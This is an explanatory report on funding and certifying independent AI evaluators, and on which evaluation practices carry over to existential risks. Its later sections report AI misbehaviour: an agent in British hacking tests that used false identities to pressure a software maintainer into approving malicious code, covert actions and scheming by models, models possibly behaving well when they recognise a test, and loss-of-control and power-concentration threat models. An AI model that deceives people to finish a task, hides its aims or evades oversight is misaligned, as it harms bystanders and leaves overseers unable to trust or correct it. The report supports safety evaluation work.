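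The fund would have separate accounts for evaluations, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. A fifth account, a protected reserve, would pay for replication, retesting and incident investigations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Without it, few people would pay to check a finding that suited both the company and its evaluator.

The design borrows from several existing institutions, each of which covers only part of the problem.

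| Institution | What the industry pays for | Where the comparison falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Public Company Accounting Oversight Board** (US) | Oversight of auditors, through compulsory fees | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| **Food and Drug Administration** (US) | Review of drug trials, through fees introduced in 1992 | Drug companies run the trials |
| **Financial Conduct Authority** (UK) | Reviews of individual firms by a "skilled person" | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
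| **Health Effects Institute** (US) | Research on air pollution, jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency | It studies a hazard and does not pass or fail a company's product |

The Health Effects Institute is the best model for research on dependence because it also studies slow harm to large numbers of people. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.

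The proposed fund has several weaknesses. All evaluators would depend on one administrator instead of many clients, and a government that disliked their findings could cut the administrator's budget. Because the administrator would pay evaluators for following their plans, a bidder could propose an easy plan and follow it perfectly. Few people have the expertise the committee would need to notice this. Tendering also takes time, and Kalkar and colleagues report that leading labs release a new model about every two months. Rotating work among pre-approved evaluators would be faster.

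These accounts would be poorly suited to studies that last for years, such as one that follows the same users for five years, because the first account pays for individual evaluations and grants for shared methods would be time-limited. Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate what the fund would cost, and they work for organisations that evaluate AI and might apply for money from it.

Without a law, the nearest equivalent is a trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before one ends early. This protects individual members from Meta, but the board still relies on the company to replenish the trust.

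### Donors, taxpayers and insurers

Donors can pay for work that no company wants. METR received about $17 million of a $38 million package for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay the new commitments over several years, so METR's annual income may not have risen fivefold, but it has far more to spend.

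Donors also influence what evaluators study. METR's *Updates* lists autonomous capabilities, AI that speeds up its own development, monitoring systems and incidents among the work the new money will fund, but does not mention manipulation or emotional dependence. Relying on one large donor is also risky. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and Epoch, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, would have trouble replacing that donor quickly.

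An evaluator that refuses company money still depends on companies. METR acknowledges that developers have given it access and credits for running their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She said METR was then open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

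Taxpayers could fund tests of products whose makers regulators cannot bill, such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered. Anthropic says that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Public funding depends on government budgets, however, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps and political shifts can weaken a government body. Combining industry and government money, as the Health Effects Institute does, would at least prevent either from ending the work alone.

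An insurer that covers lawsuits over a chatbot loses money when an evaluator misses a fault, so it has a stronger interest in accuracy than the company it insures. Brundage and colleagues want insurers to help pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for those risks. Insurance would do more about suicide and fraud, which lead to claims, than about years of quiet dependence, which usually doesn't.

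### Commercial ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. When the two companies announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work directly because, it says, the work is urgent.

Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the models that its subsidiary is supposed to criticise.

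By the day of the September announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the evaluators' open letter. According to AFP, the letter says that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Accenture or pays it according to its findings, but their joint business group conflicts with the condition on other business. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, also pointed out this conflict.

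Accenture will evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it no reason to be strict with the industry as a whole. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators must be independent of the company whose models they examine. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives two examples of this independence, owning no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it, and Accenture would not meet the second.

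In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also endorse a rule that evaluators stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues would also require disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

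Public-interest groups also have conflicts of interest. Business Today reports that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it conducts its evaluations independently, and its harsh findings on ChatGPT support that, but they don't show whether the funding has affected which products it tests or how soon it tests them. Outsiders could check this if the institute published a list of the tests it plans to run and explained any it drops.

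### Staff and facilities for studying people

New funding does not quickly lead to more evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Kalkar and colleagues also note that many evaluators share professional circles and ideas about risk with the staff of AI companies, so both groups may overlook the same problem.

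A formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to AI auditors shows how much this matters. If the mistakes of *n* auditors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Nobody has measured the figure for human evaluators, but if it were anywhere near that, hiring one psychologist would add more than hiring another engineer from the same few laboratories.

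Evaluators who study dependence need clinicians throughout a study, as well as when they design it. By OpenAI's figure, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. In a study of 2,500 people who resemble those users, that would be about four people a week. Somebody qualified must be available to respond to them. Responding will sometimes change the outcome the researchers are measuring, so they should record each intervention as a study result.

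For each language a product serves, evaluators also need a panel of people who have agreed to take part in studies. Local psychologists have to check that translated questions still measure the same thing, because a phrase that suggests loneliness in English may sound merely polite in Hindi. People who take part in too many studies learn to spot what a study is about, so evaluators must keep recruiting new participants.

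University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval before they study people, but a small charity or start-up may have no board. A board that takes two months to review each study would be too slow for products that change every two months. The board could instead approve a standard protocol once and then review only the changes for each new model. Studies that might distress people, such as by asking heavy users to stop using a product, also need a committee that sees the results as they arrive and can end the study early, like the committees that oversee clinical trials.

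Studies that follow users for years need funding that lasts longer than a one-year grant. Researchers must keep paying participants, tracing those who move and repeating the same questions, even when a newer topic would be easier to fund. If funding stops for a year, researchers cannot collect that year's answers later.

Evaluators who read private chats need a secure data room. According to its updates page, METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held thousands of conversations about suicide would be a more tempting target.

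Finally, families, doctors and users need somewhere to report harm. Staff would ask for the chat log, check it, and send urgent cases to the developer. Testers would also use the reports to choose which situations to simulate next.

### Certifying evaluators and validating methods

A certification system must examine both evaluators and their methods, because even a skilled evaluator can apply a useless method. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate for individual evaluators, renewed periodically and perhaps with specialisms by sector or region. An accredited outside body would issue it, because an evaluation firm cannot credibly certify its own staff. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest tiers of certification for auditors.

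Proficiency testing would show whether people who pass an exam can also do the work. Forensic laboratories already use it, and Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding some tests among an evaluator's ordinary cases. For example, a certifier could add 50 transcripts of known manipulation to an evaluator's workload. If the evaluator caught 45, its true detection rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. The certifier would also need to include harmless transcripts, to catch evaluators who flag everything. But experts often disagree about manipulation, and the certifier could use only transcripts on which they agree, so the score would overstate performance on the disputed cases, which matter most.

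The organisation's licence would cover only defined kinds of work, so a firm licensed to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking. The licensing body would inspect some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. If it found unsupported conclusions, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments.

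To validate a method, researchers must show that it measures what its users claim, and under what conditions. American nuclear regulators, for example, compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. Researchers can similarly check results from simulated users against those from real people. Kalkar and colleagues warn that wide use and professional acceptance are not enough to validate a method. Many methods still lack evidence that they are valid. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

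Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when no valid method exists. An evaluator that reports having too little evidence to judge should explain whether the company withheld records or the science is not ready, because a regulator can order the company to hand over records but can't resolve a lack of valid methods that way.

A report on a companion app might therefore give how often the app pleaded with departing users, since human raters can identify pleading fairly well. It might also include the finding that 11 per cent of surveyed users had tried and failed to cut down, with a note that no accepted method can yet establish whether the app caused this. This is less satisfying than a pass or a fail, but a regulator could still act on the pleading and require the company to keep monitoring its users.

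Developers could benefit if evaluation methods stayed weak, because evaluators would be unable to fail their systems. That is a good reason to pay for validating those methods from a compulsory fund rather than wait for developers to volunteer.

### An illustrative year for one evaluator

The following programme would cover five models, each in its most widely used app. Each developer releases six versions a year, and the evaluator works in three countries with different languages. Every scale, staffing level and price is an illustrative assumption, but the experiment sizes come from the calculations in the sections on persuasion and dependence.

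| Work | Scale in one year (illustrative) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated tests** | 180,000 simulated conversations | 30 releases, with 2,000 conversations per language |
| **Human reading** | 11,400 transcripts, each read twice | The automated judge flags 3 per cent; staff also read 200 unflagged transcripts per release |
| **Persuasion experiments** | 10,440 participants | One version of each model; two topics in three countries; five models and a shared control group, with 290 people in each |
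| **Repeat experiments** | 7,040 participants | Four repeats, each with two groups of 880 |
| **Year-long survey** | 2,500 users | 500 per app, of whom 60 per cent finish |
| **Two-week break from AI** | 3,925 users | 785 per app, half of them randomly assigned to stop; 80 per cent finish |

The persuasion experiments include 30 comparisons with the control groups. With a 5 per cent risk of error in each, the evaluator should expect one or two false alarms a year even if no chatbot had any effect. The evaluator can use the repeat experiments to check the most surprising results before publishing them.

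The survey would end with about 300 users per app. If 10 per cent had tried to cut down and failed, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. The break from AI would include enough people to show whether giving it up makes users of the five apps, taken together, slightly less lonely, but too few to rank the apps.

Thirty full-time staff might run the programme. Six engineers would maintain the automated tests, five psychologists would design the studies, and two statisticians would analyse them. Three clinicians would look after participants, and a contracted crisis service would cover nights. Reading the transcripts at six minutes each would take about 2,280 hours, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, so the evaluator would hire two readers. Three people would manage recruitment and translation, and one would handle ethics applications. Two would run the data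 room, two would handle incident reports, and four would cover management, law and publication. For comparison, METR has placed six people inside Anthropic alone.

| Item | Illustrative annual cost |
|---|---|
| **Staff**, at $200,000 each including overheads | $6.0 million |
| **Participants**, at $12 for an experiment, $150 for the survey and $60 for the break | $0.8 million |
| **Computing, data room, ethics board and crisis service** | $1.2 million |
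| **Total** | **$8.0 million** |

That is about 4 per cent of the $200 million a year implied by Anthropic's minimum commitment to its effort with Accenture. It works out at $1.6 million per app, which is less than a fifth of a cent per user for an app with 900 million users but 80 cents per user for one with 2 million. A sliding scale of fees would therefore matter.

Payments to participants make up only a tenth of the budget, so larger studies would be affordable. Running the break separately for each app, with 3,925 users each time, would add about $0.9 million in payments and could show which apps displace time with other people. It would be harder to find that many users of a small companion app who were willing to stop using it. The evaluator would probably need the app's company to send the invitations, either voluntarily or because a public authority required it.

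## Do these practices carry over to existential risks?

Jacob Steinhardt regards testing AI systems for harms such as flattery, loneliness and bad investment advice as preparation for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of people permanently losing the ability to shape their future. These harms do not themselves threaten humanity's survival, but if he is right, evaluators who study companion apps today are also building defences against much larger dangers.

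### Steinhardt's two premises

Steinhardt argues that if AI can exploit adults it can exploit children too, and that preventing either often requires the same institutions, such as strong evaluation regimes. Voters who want to protect children would therefore help build protections for everyone.

Taken literally, the premise about age would make child safety a cautious test for all users, because a model that couldn't exploit a 13-year-old couldn't exploit her parents either. But the argument also depends on the claim that what harms children and other vulnerable people now will harm most adults later. Steinhardt supports this claim by saying he expects more people to become vulnerable as models improve.

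*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a sufficiently persuasive AI might talk an adult into acting against her own interests, as an intelligent adult can do with a child. Experiments give this some support, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed adults' opinions more than elite debaters did. But most of that effect had faded after about ten months, and changing someone's view of a policy falls far short of getting her to act against her interests.

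Harm to children is a reason to expect harm to adults, but testers would still have to study adults separately. An engineer may accept a technical argument that a child would not understand, and a finance clerk can transfer money that no child controls. Google DeepMind found that a model's persuasiveness about investments did not predict its persuasiveness about health, so testers can probably learn little about engineers from a test with teenagers.

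The premise about institutions has better support, because the same legal office and the same evaluator can evidently work on both kinds of harm. California's attorney general can demand the audit of a children's chatbot under SB 1119. In November 2026 the state also sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Transluce, which tested how chatbots respond to simulated suicidal users, has agreed to examine OpenAI's tests for deception.

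*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that would also suit both. An organisation sets its scope and objectives, identifies risks, analyses them, decides which are acceptable and reduces the rest. The process does not fix the list of risks in advance. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage determines which impacts the organisation emphasises, whom it consults and how it measures success. An organisation that consulted only security engineers could follow every step without considering loneliness.

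### How manipulation could lead to catastrophe

People decide whether to release a model, what it may access and whether to investigate an alarm. A model that could manipulate them might escape their control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It lists persuasion among the capabilities that could undermine control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds deception to these capabilities, including deception about a system's own objectives.

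Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, call this threat little studied, and the eight experts they surveyed disagreed widely about which of their scenarios carried the most risk. The Singapore Consensus reported that experts also disagreed about the likelihood of the broader danger, loss of control, and judged AI capabilities in 2025 insufficient to cause it.

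A persuasive model could also help its owners gain power while doing exactly what they ask. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists AI-driven disinformation and automated censorship among the tools that support authoritarian rule. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a more gradual possibility, in which AI companies use powerful internal systems to influence public debate and advise governments until they displace democratic institutions as the centre of decision-making. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the AI itself seeks power by persuading people to weaken regulation and build more data centres. Its influence would be greatest where power was already concentrated, presumably because it would have fewer people to persuade.

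*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains why concentrated power might count as an existential risk. Abolishing slavery and winning votes for women both required people to shift existing power structures. With perfect surveillance, influence operations and automated enforcement, rulers might have prevented those changes. Their own values could then have become permanent, an outcome known as value lock-in.

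*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone predicting one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction, such as elections and courts, would fail. Hackenburg and colleagues are uncertain whether AI persuasion would consolidate power or work against its consolidation. If both sides in a political contest use the best models, the companies that control those models gain leverage. Tests of a model's propensities help least with the danger of concentrated power, because an obedient model would pass them. Evaluators would have to find out who was instructing the model and how many people it reached.

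Human judgement could also weaken without anyone seizing power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust in the system until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. This can happen without manipulation, but a model that flattered people into trusting it would speed up the process.

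That paper and the International AI Safety Report's discussion of loss of control both concentrate on active loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises this emphasis. It treats human control as a matter of degree, starting with individuals' control over their own lives, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. On that view, a user who can no longer make decisions without a chatbot has already lost some control.

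There is some evidence of such deference in individuals. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found users who asked permission for basic decisions, though severe cases were rare. But when Zhao and colleagues paid volunteers to give up AI for two weeks, about four in five of those who finished kept to the rules throughout. An organisation might find it harder to stop if it had already dismissed the staff who used to make the decisions. Nobody has yet shown how deference by individuals would lead to a society that could not recover.

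### The July 2026 incident in Britain

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in which social manipulation and loss of control occurred together. Its *Incident Report* covers hacking tests in late July, in which agents attempted a security challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code.

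The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and AISI concludes that the agent did so to complete its task. The agent pressured a bystander, so a test of how a chatbot treats its own users would have missed this behaviour.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the case. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional. The incident therefore shows that a model can behave this way without being told to,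 but it does not establish how often this would happen.

AISI reports that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Because a person's judgement was the safeguard, these cases link cognitive security to loss of control more directly than Steinhardt's comparison of children and adults does.

### Which practices transfer

The practice of stating claims before testing carries over well to existential risks. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, methods and required evidence in advance, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory findings. A company then can't decide after a bad result that the test was irrelevant, whether it measured flattery or sabotage. Claims about catastrophic risks may have to be stricter. A company might promise that its chatbot uses guilt in fewer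 than 1 per cent of goodbyes, but Apollo Research is checking the claim that models have never attempted subversion inside OpenAI, and one confirmed attempt would refute it.

The practice of tying findings to a model version also carries over to existential risks, although the version that matters may never go on sale. A company may give an internal model access to its code and computers long before the public can use it. The models in the British incident were running in configurations that customers cannot buy. A finding should therefore specify both the model and what it was allowed to do. Approval of a chatbot that can only answer questions should not extend to the same model with an email account and internet access.

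Checks for evaluation awareness matter even more for loss of control. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt with Apollo Research to train models not to take covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. Apollo Research (2026) has since called for evaluations that are hard to game, especially for loss of control.

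A test can also be too contrived. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute that began when AISI researchers criticized such tests. An Anthropic researcher defended the company's study of blackmail by models, saying that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that the criticism grouped his work with weaker claims. Evaluators of companion apps can avoid contrived tests more easily because people say goodbye to chatbots every day, so testers don't have to invent an unusual situation.

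A review of training incentives could help evaluate both existential risks and manipulation or dependence, with little extra work. OpenAI expects scheming to emerge when training makes a model trade off competing objectives, and compares it to a stock trader breaking the law and covering his tracks to earn more. Apollo Research considers tests of the finished model insufficient for assessing this risk and, according to Mowshowitz, will devote one of its two reports on OpenAI to training incentives. The records that show whether training rewarded subversion could also show whether it rewarded flattery or long conversations.

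Incident investigation also carries over. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading to review all 122 runs. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans to have METR conduct an independent review. According to Levy and colleagues, the institute has since built a simulated test for the behaviour. Someone investigating a chatbot's part in a delusion could work in much the same way, by preserving the log, reconstructing what happened and turning it into a test for other models.

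Near misses are more important for existential risks because nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, so evaluators need to hear about failed attempts. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. A law that required reports only after someone was harmed would miss many such cases.

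Monitoring after release only partly carries over to existential risks. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue once people are using a system, because earlier findings go out of date. Dependence develops over months, so a monthly review of usage might be enough, but a loss of control could become irreversible much sooner. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unsanctioned behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and the institute is now introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. For existential risks, such monitoring must start while a model is still in testing or internal use.

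Protected publication needs some adjustment for existential risks. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limitations. If a chatbot pleads with children not to leave, parents could reasonably expect to see examples too. An account of how a model got round its supervisors might help someone repeat the attack, so an evaluator may have to withhold details. But the evaluator should be free to warn the public that a problem exists and to send the evidence to a public authority without the company's consent. AISI was quite open, notifying GitHub first and then publishing a technical report.

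### What does not transfer

Average effects say little about a single catastrophic event. OpenAI's 0.4 per cent rate of covert actions illustrates why. If a model had that chance of acting covertly in each of 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one covert action would be

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

At the original rate of 13 per cent, at least one failure in 1,000 tasks would be practically certain. Reducing the rate is very valuable if each failure does a little harm, but it makes almost no difference over 1,000 tasks if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The covert actions in OpenAI's tests were nothing like catastrophes, so the calculation shows only why a low average failure rate can mislead.

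Persuasion experiments that measure average effects can miss rare but dangerous cases. A model might have almost no average effect on thousands of volunteers and still convince one engineer in 500 to approve something dangerous. Requiring a second engineer's approval would cut the risk to 1 in 250,000 if the two erred independently, but the risk would remain much higher if the same argument convinced both. Evaluators of catastrophic risk therefore have to examine how an organisation makes decisions, which a persuasion score does not measure.

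Researchers also could not study existential risks with anything like the trials proposed for dependence. They can ask some users to stop using a chatbot and compare them with others, but an existential catastrophe would affect everyone, leaving no control group. They have to reason from smaller failures, and may be wrong about which ones resemble a catastrophe.

Strategic deception may also be harder to detect than sycophancy. Sycophancy is usually easy to find because the model flatters testers much as it flatters anyone else. A model that deceives strategically could behave well whenever it suspects a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of persuasion. OpenAI compares such a model to a trader who breaks the law and, if he covers his tracks well, looks as honest as a law-abiding colleague and more effective. A drop in visible flattery suggests that a model has become less sycophantic,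 but it can't show whether the model has strategic aims. The inexpensive tests that universities and charities can run from ordinary accounts are therefore much less useful for detecting strategic deception.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that models then in public use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm. The agents in the British incident were being tested with safeguards removed, so the incident does not contradict this claim. But it suggests that a dangerous opportunity can arise before release, when the public has no chance to notice anything wrong.

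### Which risks crowd out which

People worried about extinction may fear that studying everyday harms will occupy the few available evaluators. Someone who spends six months studying companion apps can't spend them looking for sabotage in training records. Legislators who have passed a popular law on children's chatbots may also feel they have dealt with AI safety. Because extinction would be permanent and affect everyone, even a small chance of it could justify a large share of the funding.

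Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that focusing on catastrophe puts an agenda set by developers ahead of harms that are known, already happening and more common. The result could be a profession that is very good at answering developers' questions but of little help to organisations deciding whether and how to use AI. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

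Even a neutral process can give more weight to catastrophic harms than to gradual ones. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to a safety standard suited to protecting human life and physical integrity. Preventing suicide fits that aim, but preventing a widower from gradually losing his friends fits it less well.

So far, the evidence supports Kalkar and colleagues' worry more than the opposite worry. American audit mandates, OpenAI's embedded assessments and METR's plans for its new funding are all weighted towards catastrophic risks. There is little sign that concern about chatbots has taken money from work on loss of control, though this could change if child-safety groups became the main political supporters of evaluation. A shared fund could protect both kinds of work by guaranteeing each a minimum share.

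### Evidence for a single regime

Researchers could first test whether everyday manipulation predicts more dangerous behaviour. They would measure how often about 30 models flatter or deceive simulated users, then run the same models in sealed simulations and record how often they deceive bystanders to complete a task. Thirty models would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The researchers should compare models of similar capability, because newer models might do better on both tests through improved training alone. Earlier work found almost no relation between manipulation in different settings, so a weak correlation is quite likely. That would be a reason to keep the tests separate, although the same institution could run both.

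Evaluators could use embedded assessments to test whether the two kinds of work compete. In a random half of the next 20 assessments, they would also examine a claim about users, such as that training never rewarded the model for prolonging conversations. Independent reviewers would then count the serious findings about loss of control in each half. If examining the extra claim revealed problems for users without noticeably reducing the number of loss-of-control findings, the case for sharing evaluators would be much stronger. With 20 assessments, reviewers could detect only a large reduction, so the experiment would have to continue as more companies admitted evaluators.

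Reviewers could use past incidents to decide which practices to share. They might take 20 cases of harm to users and 20 cases in which agents exceeded their authority, and judge which practice would have revealed each one earliest. If reviews of training incentives ranked near the top for both, a single team could carry them out. If harm to users came to light mainly through complaints and usage records, and loss of control mainly through live monitoring, separate teams with the same legal powers would make more sense.
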